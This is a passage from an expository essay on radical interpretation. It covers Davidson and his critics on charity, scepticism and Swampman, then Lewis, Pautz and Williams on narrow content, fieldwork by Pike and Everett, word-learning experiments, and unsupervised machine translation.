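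One of Sosa's two further complaints is that a presumption in favour of all beliefs applies to the astrologer's beliefs as well as the astronomer's. Davidson can reply that the presumption comes in degrees and is stronger for a belief that fits with a larger and more significant body of other beliefs. But then we need to know what makes the astronomer's beliefs better supported, and Davidson admitted that his argument left the task of stating the conditions for knowledge "almost untouched".

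The other complaint is about Davidson's 1983 claim that a person has only to reflect on what a belief is to see that most of his basic beliefs are true. Sosa points out that this would protect only the few people who have followed Davidson's reasoning. Davidson later called this part of his argument a mistake and said that people are justified in trusting their perceptual beliefs whether or not they can explain why. Sosa thinks this brings him close to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a source that is usually right. On that view, the astrologer's neighbour can know that it is raining without knowing Davidson's argument.

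### Should it be possible to doubt everything?

In 1986 McGinn used Davidson's conclusion as an argument against him. He argued that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not even arise. Since they obviously do arise, he concluded, interpretation can't be charitable by its nature.

Davidson accepts the first step and welcomes the result. He said that he had not set out to refute the sceptic, but that anybody who accepts his account of communication can tell the sceptic "to get lost". So the dispute is about whether the sceptic's doubts make sense, and centuries of discussion don't show that they do. Davidson thinks the doubts sometimes rest on a fallacy, in which people conclude that all our beliefs might be false together because any one of them might be false. The same reasoning would imply that every ticket might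 lose in a lottery that must have a winner.

This explains some sceptical reasoning, but hardly all of it. The woman whose brain was removed last night could describe that as a possibility and wonder whether it had happened to her, without committing any fallacy. McGinn is right that such a doubt makes sense, but it is compatible with Davidson's kind of charity, since most of her general beliefs are still true. To refute Davidson, McGinn needs a case in which nearly all of someone's beliefs are false. His candidate is the brain that has been in a tank since birth, but the two sides disagree about what that brain believes. His reductio will therefore persuade mainly those who already think that it has false beliefs about trees.

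Barry Stroud tried to answer the sceptic with the weaker claim that, even if someone's beliefs could be mostly false, no interpreter could find them so, because she has to agree with most of the beliefs she ascribes. Concluding that one's own beliefs are mostly false would be like saying "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining." Sosa doubts that this helps. Nobody can sensibly say that sentence, but a person can easily believe it is raining when it isn't. Sosa concludes that an answer to the sceptic needs the stronger claim that no believer could be massively wrong, which facts about interpretation alone don't establish.

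### Swampman

The woman's brain encountered trees in the past, but there are none in front of it this morning. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson imagines the opposite case. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and apparently returns their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

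Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and can't remember his house. It can't mean what he means by "house" either, because it did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give the sound that meaning, or any meaning. He does not see how Swampman can be said to have any thoughts. He adds in a footnote that an accidentally or artificially created object could think. Swampman needs time to acquire a history of causal interactions with things in the world, and Davidson requires the same of a computer.

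Some of these verdicts are easier to accept than others. Remembering a house does seem to require having been there. But when *Retraction Watch*, a post on the language blog Language Log, quoted the passage in 2023, one reader commented that Swampman clearly does know the friends' names, even though it never learned them. Another expected a physical replica to have all the original's thoughts. A third, closer to Davidson, pointed out that a roll of dice that happens to match your phone number doesn't contain any knowledge of it. Unlike the dice, though, Swampman can dial the number, notice a wrong digit and ask for you by name.

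It is much harder to believe that Swampman has no thoughts about the door it is opening. An interpreter who met it that afternoon would hear it say "That's a house" in front of houses, and hear it take the remark back when it discovered that one of them was a film set. She would interpret it as she interprets anyone else. If she then learned about the lightning, Davidson would say she must withdraw every belief and meaning she had ascribed to it, even though her predictions kept coming true. Lepore and Ludwig noticed this tension between Swampman and radical interpretation. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) argues that they underestimated the tension, because the example brings two incompatible accounts of meaning into conflict.

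Davidson could reply that a *fully informed* interpreter would have known about the swamp. But he would still have to explain why an event that makes no difference to anything Swampman says or does would deprive it of every thought. He says his case for externalism doesn't need science fiction, because it rests on how people learn words and how interpreters identify what others mean. By 1999 he regretted using both Swampman and the omniscient interpreter. But dropping the story doesn't solve the problem if having thoughts still requires a causal history.

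Some critics conclude that externalism is false. Others keep externalism and drop the requirement of a history. Sosa suggests that having the concept of fire may take only a disposition to respond to fires, in which case Swampman would have the concept immediately. But if only present causes count, the woman whose brain is in the tank already has true beliefs about state T on her first morning, which seems wrong. An externalist who wants Swampman to think about houses and the woman to be mistaken about trees could say that a belief is about whatever would prompt it in *normal* conditions, but would then have to explain what is normal for a creature that came into existence an hour ago.

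## Could interpretation begin inside the subject instead?

Karl walks past a field, sees a fibreglass cow that would fool anybody at that distance, and says "Cow". He grew up among real cows and doesn't know that anyone makes fake ones. Davidson's interpreter can easily account for this mistake. She has often seen cows prompt the word, so she takes it to mean *cow* and ascribes a false belief to Karl, which she expects him to give up once he examines the fake up close.

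But suppose Karl has a physical duplicate, Otto, who has never been near a cow. Otto has lived since birth among models that walk, graze and moo, and by an enormous coincidence the same light and sound have reached him as reached Karl. Otto now looks at a fibreglass cow and also says "Cow". Davidson's argument about the teacher who mistakes fakes for cows implies that Otto's word covers the models he learned it from, so Otto is right and Karl is wrong. This verdict is not quite secure, because Otto would be as startled as Karl to find this one hollow, and he might take the word back. Anyone who thinks the two men believe the same thing needs a way of interpreting them that doesn't start with the objects around them.

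### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) asks how to work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means from a complete physical description of him. Lewis wants Karl's beliefs and desires expressed both in our language and in Karl's. He assumes that the physical facts determine all this, as far as anything does, so two people with the same physical description can't differ in what they believe or mean.

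Lewis says the description covers the light, sound and chemicals Karl absorbs and the forces he exerts on his surroundings. He does not mention the objects the light came from, so his starting point seems closer to Quine's stimulations than to Davidson's rabbits. If the description stops at Karl's skin, it is equally true of Otto, and Lewis's assumption already implies that the two men believe the same things.

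Six principles connect the physical facts with the rest. Lewis takes them from common sense and leaves specialist science out, because he thinks these platitudes are what define belief, desire and meaning:

- *Charity.* Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want, by our lights.
- *Rationalization.* His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Of all the things he could have done at a given moment, the one he did has the highest expected utility, or ties for it.
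- *Truthfulness.* His beliefs and desires about speech make him party to a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
- *Generativity.* The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation.* The sentences he is disposed to utter normally express things he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

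Like Grandy's principle of humanity, Lewis's charity allows for errors that we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. Lewis suggests a more exact version, in which a single inductive method must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. Similarly, a single set of basic values must yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly the desires we ascribe to Karl when combined with his. The match is only rough because training can change the method and the values. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

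Lewis would rather settle Karl's attitudes first and turn to his language afterwards. At the field, this goes as follows:

1. The interpreter considers the light that has reached Karl's eyes over the years and what he is doing now, which is holding a handful of grass over the gate. Somebody with that history ought to believe that a cow is there, and this belief, together with a wish to feed the cow, explains the grass. So she ascribes a false belief to him before she has interpreted a single word.
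2. She finds that Karl wants not to say "Cow" unless a cow is present, thinks that other people want the same, and believes that a cow is present when he hears them say it. These attitudes make him party to a convention under which "Cow" is true if and only if a cow is present.
3. Since she now knows what he believes and what his sentences mean, she can also say which of his own sentences he believes.

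Lewis contrasts this with a procedure modelled on Davidson's, which starts from the sentences Karl accepts. He complains that it treats language too much as a display of belief and too little as a social practice, and that it doesn't use Karl's non-verbal behaviour to work out what he believes. Davidson's problem may therefore have many solutions even if Lewis's larger problem has roughly one.

Even Lewis accepts that the reference of single words stays open, as with Quine's rabbits, and that several interpretations may fit a muddled person equally imperfectly. But he refuses to believe that two different sets of beliefs could both fit every constraint perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he says, it would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. This makes his position hard to refute, but leaves open the possibility that one of the missing constraints concerns the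 environment.

### Belief "in the head"

The 1974 essay states Karl's beliefs using our word "cow", which, if externalists are right, gets its meaning partly from the cows around us. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, wants to ascribe the belief that governs behaviour and is "in the head", and he says that such ascriptions will not much resemble ordinary belief sentences. In an example he takes from Kripke, a man called Pierre has heard of a pretty city under the name "Londres". We say that Pierre believes London is pretty, but this is only partly about his psychology. If the city he had heard of by that name had been Bristol, and Pierre himself had been no different, we would have said that he believed Bristol was pretty, though for Lewis the beliefs that explain what Pierre does would have been the same.

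Two men can both think "I am a fool", and the thought may be true of one and false of the other. Karl and Otto can share a narrow belief in the same way, perhaps that this is one of the things people around here call cows. That belief would be false in Karl's case and presumably true in Otto's.

In the same postscripts, Lewis adds the qualification that he now thinks the interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for people of Karl's kind, not for Karl alone. He compares this with a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a defect in one calculator stopped this state from having its usual effects, we would still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state is for in calculators of this model. Likewise, if Karl is in the state that in people generally amounts to believing oneself a fool,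 he may have that belief even if his own behaviour would not suggest it.

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, thinks this qualification weakens the case for narrow content. If two physical duplicates can differ in belief because they belong to different kinds, then belief doesn't depend only on what is inside the believer, and it's unclear why anyone should want a notion of content that depends almost entirely on what is inside. But the qualification makes belief depend on other people, not on cows. Karl and Otto are both human, so Lewis can still say that they believe the same thing.

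Another of Stalnaker's objections is harder to answer. An interpreter can make nearly any belief fit Karl's behaviour by adjusting his desires. His handful of grass fits the belief that a bear is at the gate if he wants to annoy a bear. To rule out such interpretations, the interpreter has to consider what causes Karl's beliefs as well as what they lead him to do. Lewis himself, in a 1994 passage that Stalnaker quotes, says that perception keeps giving us new, mostly true beliefs about our surroundings. If this is one of the constraints on interpretation, Karl's surroundings do help to fix what he believes.

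Lewis could respond with the 1974 version of charity, because it ties Karl's beliefs to the light that reached him rather than to whatever reflected it. Nobody with our inductive habits would infer a bear from that light. However, this compares Karl with an interpreter whose own beliefs are already about cows and bears, and the same question arises about her beliefs.

In the 1980s Lewis used another constraint, favouring interpretations on which words stand for relatively natural properties. "Cow" then stands for cows, not an arbitrary assortment of cows and buses. Stalnaker replies that this helps only if there are words to interpret. Bodily movements don't contain predicates, so Lewis would seem to need sentences inside Karl's head, but he had wanted to leave open whether thought takes the form of sentences.

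Stalnaker also doubts that narrow content could explain how people communicate. On Lewis's account from those years, each word gets its narrow meaning from everything the speaker believes. When Karl learns that cows can swim, the narrow content of nearly everything he says about cows changes, and he no longer quite shares it with a neighbour who hasn't heard. Lewis can answer that both are still talking about the same animals, but that explains their communication by content that depends on the animals, rather than by narrow content.

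### Experience first

An interpreter who follows McGinn and begins with the speaker's experience would first conclude that Karl is having the sort of experience that cows give people. If Karl trusts that experience, he believes that a cow is there, and he says "Cow" to express that belief. At this stage it doesn't matter whether a cow is really there, so Karl's mistake needs no special treatment, and the interpreter ascribes the same belief to Otto. But if the experience counts as an experience of a cow because cows usually cause it, the interpreter still relies on the environment to identify the experience.

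Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, blocks this by arguing that the brain alone determines what a person experiences. On this view, a brain in an empty void that was in the same states as Karl's brain throughout its life would have all of Karl's experiences. It would also share many of his beliefs, except those that depend on particular surroundings, but nearly all the beliefs it shared would be false in its case. Pautz therefore agrees with the interpreter who concluded that the brain in the tank was wrong about nearly everything.

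Pautz starts with experience and builds up the rest in stages. Karl's experiences and his dispositions to act fix a limited range of simple beliefs and desires, which give him meanings for simple words. The way he uses language then gives meaning to words such as "democracy", which let him have beliefs he couldn't have had without them.

Pautz adopts Lewis's method for the simple beliefs. Suppose Karl, who does not yet have any language, ducks as a rock flies towards him. His movements fit the interpretation that he thinks the rock is flying away, wants it to hit him, and believes that ducking will magically bring it back. Pautz rejects this interpretation because Karl's experience gives him a reason to believe that the rock is approaching, and because it is unreasonable to want a rock to hit one's head. The correct interpretation is the one on which Karl departs least from rationality, which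 also rules out the interpretation with the bear at the gate.

It also explains why a creature without language can have some beliefs and not others, whereas Davidson denied that it could have any. Suppose Karl has no language, but some mechanism makes him wave his arms whenever exactly 167 shells are in front of him. An interpreter could say that he believes there are 167 shells and wants to wave at 167, or equally that he believes there are 168 and wants to wave at 168. Neither interpretation is best, because his experience gives him no reason to believe one number rather than the other. When there are three shells, his experience does give him reason to believe that there are three, so he can believe it.

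Pautz thinks that the contents of experience are thin, including colours, shapes and movements but not properties like being a tomato. If so, Karl's experience presents a large shape with four legs, which the fibreglass really has, but does not present the thing in the field as a cow. His only mistake is the belief he forms from the experience, that the thing is a cow. Pautz allows that Karl can have beliefs about everyday categories, presumably including *cow*, before he can speak.

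Pautz gives two reasons to think that the brain alone fixes experience. First, he cites research in psychophysics and neuroscience suggesting that the colours, smells and pains people experience depend on their neural processing, and not just on which external properties their senses respond to. Second, he imagines a planet where every object has a smaller one sealed inside it. Black objects contain red ones, white objects contain green ones, and a fast chemical process preserves these pairings when an object changes colour. When somebody there looks at a black object, his brain state tracks the black outside and the red inside about equally well. If tracking determined his experience, either there would be no answer to whether the object looks black or red to him, or some trivial difference between two causal relations would decide it, and Pautz finds both incredible.

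This is Davidson's old problem of determining which of a thought's many causes it is about. Davidson brought in a second creature to pick out the right cause, whereas Pautz appeals to consciousness. He treats being conscious of something as a basic relation, which he doesn't explain in physical terms, so Lewis's physical description of Karl is no longer enough to interpret him. Pautz accepts this, and concludes that a robot organised like Karl but without experiences would have many equally good interpretations and no single correct one.

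### Functions inherited from ancestors

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, also begins with perception and action, but explains their content by biological function. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of the book, sets out the steps for Sally, one of our ancestors who lived before language:

1. A perceptual state of Sally's represents something red and round if its function is to occur in response to red, round things.
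2. An inner state that starts a movement, which Williams calls a proto-decision, represents the movement that it has the function of producing.
3. Her beliefs and desires are those that make her most rational, given what she perceives and decides. Being rational includes responding to reasons as well as being consistent.
4. Once she has a language, conventions link the sentences she actually utters to her beliefs. The simplest set of rules that fits these sentences gives the meanings of all the others.

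Pautz (2021) gives an example of the third step. Sally sees a ripe tomato and picks it. She would be consistent if she believed it was a lump of mud and wanted to eat mud. But her perception gives her a reason to believe something red and round is there, so the interpretation on which she wants a tomato makes better sense of her.

The environment therefore enters Williams's account at the most basic level, though it need not be Sally's present environment. A state can have its function because of what it did for her ancestors, and it keeps that function even when something unusual triggers it. Perceptual contents are thin here too, so Karl's perception does not misrepresent the fibreglass cow, and his mistake is again in the belief.

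Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, offers a reason to interpret someone as believing that a cow is there, and not that there is either a cow or a convincing model of one. He argues that people use general concepts to explain what they observe, and that oddly assembled properties make bad explanations. An interpreter who ascribes concepts of such properties therefore makes the thinker out to be less responsive to reasons. This holds even if the thinker's explanation is false. If a demon with a tennis racquet keeps knocking red balls upwards, Sally may wrongly conclude that all red balls turn upwards, but she is still thinking about red.

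Otto's visual states have the same inherited functions as Karl's, and real cows would explain what Otto has seen just as well as they explain what Karl has seen. So perhaps Williams's interpreter should ascribe to Otto a false belief about cows, even though he has never met one. An account that starts with the environment can therefore lead to the internalist's conclusion that Karl and Otto believe the same thing, because the relevant environment is the one that shaped their species.

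Williams disagrees with the internalist about creatures that have no such past. His version of Swampman is a duplicate of Sally, produced by a random collision of particles in a world with no other life. The duplicate's inner states have no functions, so on this account she perceives nothing as round and has no reason to believe that anything is. Williams admits that he resists ascribing contents to her only "with effort". He adds that it takes the same effort not to think that something red is *supposed* to trigger her reddish experience. That thought must be mistaken if functions come from history, and he treats the temptation to ascribe contents to her as the same error. The reply is ingenious, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who is more confident that the duplicate sees a round shape than that any theory of function is true.

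A brain state's evolved functions may also conflict. Pautz imagines a baby whose parents belong to different species. A certain brain state evolved to respond to a blue sky in the father's species and to a yellow sky in the mother's. The baby is born without eyes and one day hallucinates a colour when its brain enters that state. Pautz thinks the hallucination must look some definite way to the baby, but the baby's ancestry does not determine which. Williams leaves the nature of conscious experience open, so he could say that the hallucination looks a definite way but that what it represents is indeterminate.

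### What may the interpreter know?

Davidson's best reply to anyone who begins with experience is to ask how the interpreter finds out what Karl is experiencing. Karl can't tell her, because she doesn't understand him yet. A brain scan would help only if she already knew which brain states go with which experiences, and researchers normally learn that by showing people things and asking what they see. So she has to look over the gate herself, see what looks like a cow, and assume that it looks much the same to Karl. She infers his experience from the shared environment, where Davidson said she must start. Davidson would then add his premise that an interpreter could discover everything there is to meaning.

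An internalist can accept all of this except the premise, because limits on an interpreter's evidence need not be limits on what content is. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne considers Davidson's inference from the social nature of language to the claim that observable behaviour entirely determines meaning. Byrne grants for the sake of argument that people learn languages by observing speakers, but denies that the conclusion follows. We learn a great deal about the world from evidence that doesn't determine it. For example, an astronomer can discover a planet from a slight dimming of a star, even though something else could have dimmed it.

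Byrne also shows that an interpreter with restricted evidence can miss beliefs. He argues against interpretivism, which he defines as the thesis that we can know by reflection alone that a person has a belief if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would ascribe it. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit on a walk, give no sign of it, and have forgotten it by the time you get home. You believed that a rabbit was there, and would have said so if you had met a hunter. But an interpreter who knew only what you actually did would miss the belief.

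She may also ascribe beliefs that a person doesn't have. In another of Byrne's examples, a man reaches for a cup and says it is on the table. He thinks the cup is an illusion, but doesn't want the trickster to know he has noticed. Karl could be pretending too. If he has realised that the cow at the gate is fibreglass and is humouring the farmer, he will say "Cow" and hold out the grass just as he would if he believed it was real.

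To exclude this, the interpreter must know what Karl *would* do in other circumstances, for instance if he thought the farmer had gone home. Quine's linguist gets some of this knowledge by asking questions and extrapolating, but no sample of answers guarantees that she extrapolates correctly. If we give her all of it, as Lewis does, she is no longer an idealised fieldworker. Byrne concludes that reflection on an anthropologist's position can't support interpretivism. He does not count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis asks what determines Karl's beliefs rather than who could discover them.

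It is also hard to say which evidence a restriction should exclude. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* uses the example of bees, which see ultraviolet light. An interpreter who relied on her own eyes would miss the colours that bees respond to, so she should surely be allowed to use optics. But if she may use one piece of theory, there seems to be no principled reason to deny her any other evidence.

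A separate dispute is whether she should use facts about Karl's inner workings. In his book, Williams required each belief to correspond to a distinct inner state. He did this to exclude Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. Pautz objected that the requirement also excludes a creature whose brain is a network without a separate state for each belief, even though such a creature surely believes there is a tomato in front of it when it sees one and reaches for it. Williams agreed that he had to revise the requirement, but he still thinks inner workings matter. He says that a creature run by a lookup table would be "as dumb as a toaster" even if it had all of Sally's conscious experiences.

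An interpreter with unlimited evidence knows about the models in Otto's past as well as the state of his brain. Removing the limits on her evidence takes away Davidson's reason for saying that she *must* explain Otto's belief by its outside causes, but it gives her no reason to ignore those causes.

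## How far do observed surroundings, or text alone, settle meaning in practice?

A few linguists have had to learn a language without sharing another language with its speakers. The National Academy of Sciences' *Kenneth Lee Pike* (2004) recounts that Pike, an American linguist, knew no Spanish when he went to live among the Mixtec of southern Mexico in 1935. The villagers knew none either, so he learned Mixtec by using it.

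### Leaves, sticks and a willing speaker

A year later, a student asked Pike how linguists could work without translation. Pike (1996) recalls in *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration* that he showed her by starting to analyse her own language, Dutch. For decades afterwards he gave "monolingual demonstrations", usually in front of an audience, with a speaker of a language he did not know. He brought leaves of different sizes (from the same plant if possible), sticks, stones and fruit.

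Thomas (2020), in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, describes a demonstration that Pike filmed in 1977. It went in this order:

1. Pike greets the speaker in Mixtec, which the speaker doesn't know, and writes down the reply as a greeting.
2. He holds up an object and apparently asks in Mixtec what it is called. He repeats the answer and writes it down with a guess at its meaning. After two objects he drops the Mixtec and just holds things up expectantly.
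3. He elicits words for colours and numbers, and nouns combined with possessives and adjectives.
4. He acts out events such as "I hit you" and "The stick falls" to get verbs, and builds up to longer sentences.

After twenty minutes, Pike explains the language's sounds and basic grammar to the audience. The speaker then switches to English, goes through Pike's guesses with him and reveals that the language is Javanese. Quine's linguist never gets to check a translation this way.

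Pike also asks for names, whereas Quine's linguist asks questions that the speaker can accept or reject. Pike's way is faster, but it works only if the speaker realises that Pike wants the name of the thing in his hand. One man, shown a stick, replied, "That is something that you kill birds with," and similar answers held Pike up for an hour. Another time, Pike had elicited "You are walking" and wanted "He is walking", but the speaker said, "He is a good man, isn't he?" One woman answered his greeting in Mandarin, named household things in her home language and market goods in a trade language. Pike thought these were all one language, and he learned that they weren't because she told his wife.

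In these cases Pike and the speaker were attending to the same things, but misunderstood what he was asking for or which language she was answering in. Thomas notes that Pike assumes speakers will read his gestures correctly. Pike also recommended telling speakers beforehand which of their languages to use, which a radical interpreter could not do. In the film he says that a linguist can break into an unknown language because "mankind is one", an assumption close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

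Daniel Everett, who modelled his own demonstrations on Pike's, did his best-known fieldwork among the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon. He hunted, fished and farmed with them, and practised what he had learned around the village. As Thomas retells it, he had repeatedly failed to elicit their words for the left and right hand. Then, on a walk in the jungle, he heard one man tell another to "Turn upriver!", although there was no river nearby. He realised that the Pirahã give directions by fixed features of the landscape rather than by the speaker's body, which is why holding up his hands had not helped. Thomas thinks staged demonstrations encourage this kind of mistake because they depend on each English word having a simple counterpart.

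Few linguists work with speakers with whom they share no language at all. Everett himself estimates that learning the local language first adds at least six months. González Pérez (2024) found in rural China that even a basic or intermediate command of a language can improve a linguist's description of it, a much more modest claim than Pike's. Fieldwork supports Davidson's view that an interpreter starts with objects both people can see, but it also shows how much the interpreter relies on the speaker to understand what the interpreter is doing.

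### Guessing the word from a silent film

Psychologists have measured more directly how much a scene reveals about a word. Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, filmed four mothers playing with toddlers and identified the 24 nouns and 24 verbs the mothers used most. They then showed the films without sound to 84 American undergraduates. A beep marked each time a mother said the mystery word, and after six beeps the students made a final guess. The students already had the relevant concepts, so any difficulty had to come from the evidence.

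The students identified 45 per cent of the nouns but only 15 per cent of the verbs. Seeing more scenes helped with some words. Of the 28 students who saw the clips for "nose", nine first guessed "elephant", but by the end 19 had settled on "nose". With other words, students drifted towards guesses such as "look" and "toy", which fit almost any scene of a mother playing with a child. Any six scenes have something in common, so looking for a common element can lead to a guess that is too general. Nobody ever guessed "know", "think", "like", "love", "say", "have", "make" or "pop".

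The verbs seem to have been harder because they are harder to picture. A separate group rated how easy each word was to picture, and once Gillette and colleagues accounted for these ratings, whether a word was a noun or a verb made no further difference. Some verbs that are easy to picture are still hard to tell apart. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* gives the example of "chase" and "flee", which describe the same event from different points of view.

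In another experiment, Gillette and colleagues gave six groups of twenty people different kinds of evidence about 24 verbs, all from the same conversations:

| Evidence | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Silent clips | 7.7% |
| The nouns in each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Silent clips and the nouns | 29% |
| Whole sentences with nonsense words for all nouns and verbs | 51.7% |
| Whole sentences with a nonsense word for the verb only | 75% |
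| Silent clips and those sentences | 90.4% |

People who saw only sentences such as "Did you gorp that the blick is in the dax?", with no scene, did far better than people who watched the clips. The word "that" greatly narrows down the possible verbs, because you can *see* or *know* that something is in the refrigerator, but you can't *go* that it is. From sentence structure alone, people identified "see", "look", "want", "know", "like" and "think" 90 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the other verbs.

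However, these people already knew English, including which verbs can come before "that". A radical interpreter has to work out the grammar before she can use it. According to Trueswell (2016), children can't use such linguistic clues either until they have learned a "seed" vocabulary by observation, mostly names of whole objects. Children therefore seem to work in a different order from Davidson's interpreter, who looks for "and" and "not" first and turns to sentences about rain in a second stage. Davidson wasn't describing how children learn, but the result suggests that the second stage is the one a beginner can't do without.

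### One good scene, or many poor ones?

Kurt's interpreter compares many wet and dry days, but ordinary learners may not keep such careful records. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) showed adults 40-second silent clips of parents talking to infants and had them guess a word the parent used. At least half the viewers guessed correctly for only 7 per cent of the clips, none of which were for verbs. For 90 per cent of the clips, fewer than a third did.

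Medina and colleagues then replaced the beeps with invented words and showed people five clips for each word, at most one of them informative. The order of the clips mattered, which it shouldn't if learners remember every scene and compare them at the end. When the informative clip came first, 66 per cent of guesses were right straight away and 41 per cent were still right after the fifth clip. People did significantly worse when it came third or fifth, and they did not improve when none of the clips was informative. Medina and colleagues concluded that learners keep a single guess until something contradicts it, and remember neither the alternatives nor the details of earlier scenes.

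Later researchers have disputed how far this applies to real learning. Fung and Johnson, in *Revisiting the debate*, object that the experiments are unlike ordinary life, partly because people have to state a guess after every clip. The early studies also filmed from across the room, whereas a child sees a toy from close up. Chen, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Seeking Meaning*, used cameras on toddlers' heads and tested only verbs for visible actions, such as "shake" and "stack". People correctly guessed 23 per cent of these from silent clips and 54 per cent when they also heard the rest of the sentence. When people saw all the clips for one verb together, they could refine their guesses from one clip to the next. So people can combine evidence from several scenes under favourable conditions, which here included knowing that the clips in each set shared a verb.

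In *Using an Egocentric Human Simulation Paradigm to quantify referential and semantic ambiguity*, Caplan, Peng and colleagues (2023) separated the question of which object the parent was talking about from the question of what the parent called it. Earlier studies had combined the two. Their clips also showed where the child was looking. People guessed the exact word only 34 per cent of the time overall, but 78 per cent when they had picked the right toy. More than half of the remaining errors were synonyms, such as "bunny" for "rabbit".

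People who had found the rabbit rarely went on to choose an odd meaning, but they were English speakers guessing what other English speakers call a toy. The experiment shows that people who share concepts and a vocabulary have little trouble once they find the right object. Quine's worry about "gavagai" remains, because no participant would have considered rabbit stages, so the experiment can't show that the scene rules them out.

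A computer model starts with fewer assumptions of this kind. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children. The models learned to match each word with the images that occurred alongside it. In a test with 60 common objects, the best model picked the right picture from four options 82 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

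That model, however, used a vision system that others had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Models that learned to see only from the children's videos did much worse. This result fairly directly supports Quine's argument that repeated scenes are no use to a learner who has no sense of which scenes are alike.

Frank and colleagues also found that the speech referred to something visible in only about 10 per cent of cases (perhaps 16 by human judgments). Training on those cases alone raised the score to 89 per cent, and training without them lowered it sharply. But the researchers found these cases using another AI model already trained on English. A child has to recognise them some other way, perhaps by following the parent's gaze.

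### Two languages and no dictionary

If people can identify half of a set of verbs from nonsense sentences, text alone may contain more information about meaning than Quine's linguist could use. The strongest evidence comes from programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without a dictionary, translated sentences or pictures.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did this for single words. Their method starts by giving each word an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers based on which words tend to appear near it. "Cat" gets numbers close to those for "dog" and far from those for "parliament". The numbers for "gato" come from Spanish text only, so they look nothing like the numbers for "cat". But "gato" is close to "perro" and far from "parlamento". If we treat the embeddings as points in space, the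 English points and the Spanish points form roughly the same shape, and the program looks for a rotation *W* that places one over the other:

1. A second program tries to tell the rotated English points from the Spanish ones, and the first adjusts *W* to make this as hard as possible.
2. Common words that are now each other's nearest neighbours, such as "cat" and "gato", become a provisional dictionary.
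3. The program calculates the rotation that best fits this dictionary, which is the one that minimises the sum of ‖*Wx* − *y*‖² over all pairs of an English point *x* and a Spanish point *y*.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the improved rotation.

The program's first choice was correct for about 82 per cent of test words translated from English into Spanish, but for only about a third from English into Chinese. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to whole sentences. The system makes rough translations, learns to turn them back into the original sentences, and uses what it has learned to improve its translations. On a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 28 for English and French, at least 11 points above earlier systems of this kind.

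The method depends heavily on how similar the languages and texts are. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that it got almost no words right from English into Estonian or Finnish. Accuracy rose to around 30 per cent when they gave the program a starting dictionary of words spelled identically in both languages. The method also broke down when the two sets of texts were about different subjects, such as parliamentary debates in one language and medicine in the other. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) reported similar problems with whole sentences in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*

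More recent work applies the idea to AI models. Different models turn the same passage into different embeddings, or lists of numbers, and one model's embeddings can't be used directly with another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system to convert one model's embeddings into another's without seeing the same passage in both forms. The system learns to make the converted embeddings look like the other model's and return to roughly their starting point when converted back. For some pairs of models, the converted embeddings had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. These models had learned from similar collections of human writing, so they had more in common than two isolated peoples would.

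These procedures make no use of the speakers' surroundings, but this doesn't show that interpretation can begin without them, because the procedures produce only a translation manual in Quine's sense. Such a manual pairs "gato" with "cat" and leaves the meaning of both words open. An English speaker can use it because she already understands "cat", and she learned that word, or the words that explain it, among things that she and other people could see.

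The environment probably also explains why the two sets of points have similar shapes. Cats catch mice in both Spain and England, and people write about it in both languages. The failure with texts on different subjects fits this explanation. An internalist could answer that the shapes match because Spanish and English speakers have similar minds. The translation scores don't settle which explanation is right, since both are presumably partly true.

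Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that text alone can't fully settle meaning, however much of it there is. On Twin Earth, a different liquid, XYZ, takes the place of water, but in 1750 its inhabitants would have written about rivers, rain and thirst just as people on Earth did. So a program would have paired their word for XYZ with "water", the same mistake a visitor from Earth would have made. In ordinary cases, though, an interpreter who already understands one language may be able to learn another without observing its speakers' surroundings. This is an exception to Davidson's claim about evidence, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't yet understand a language.

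### When could a program translate a whale?

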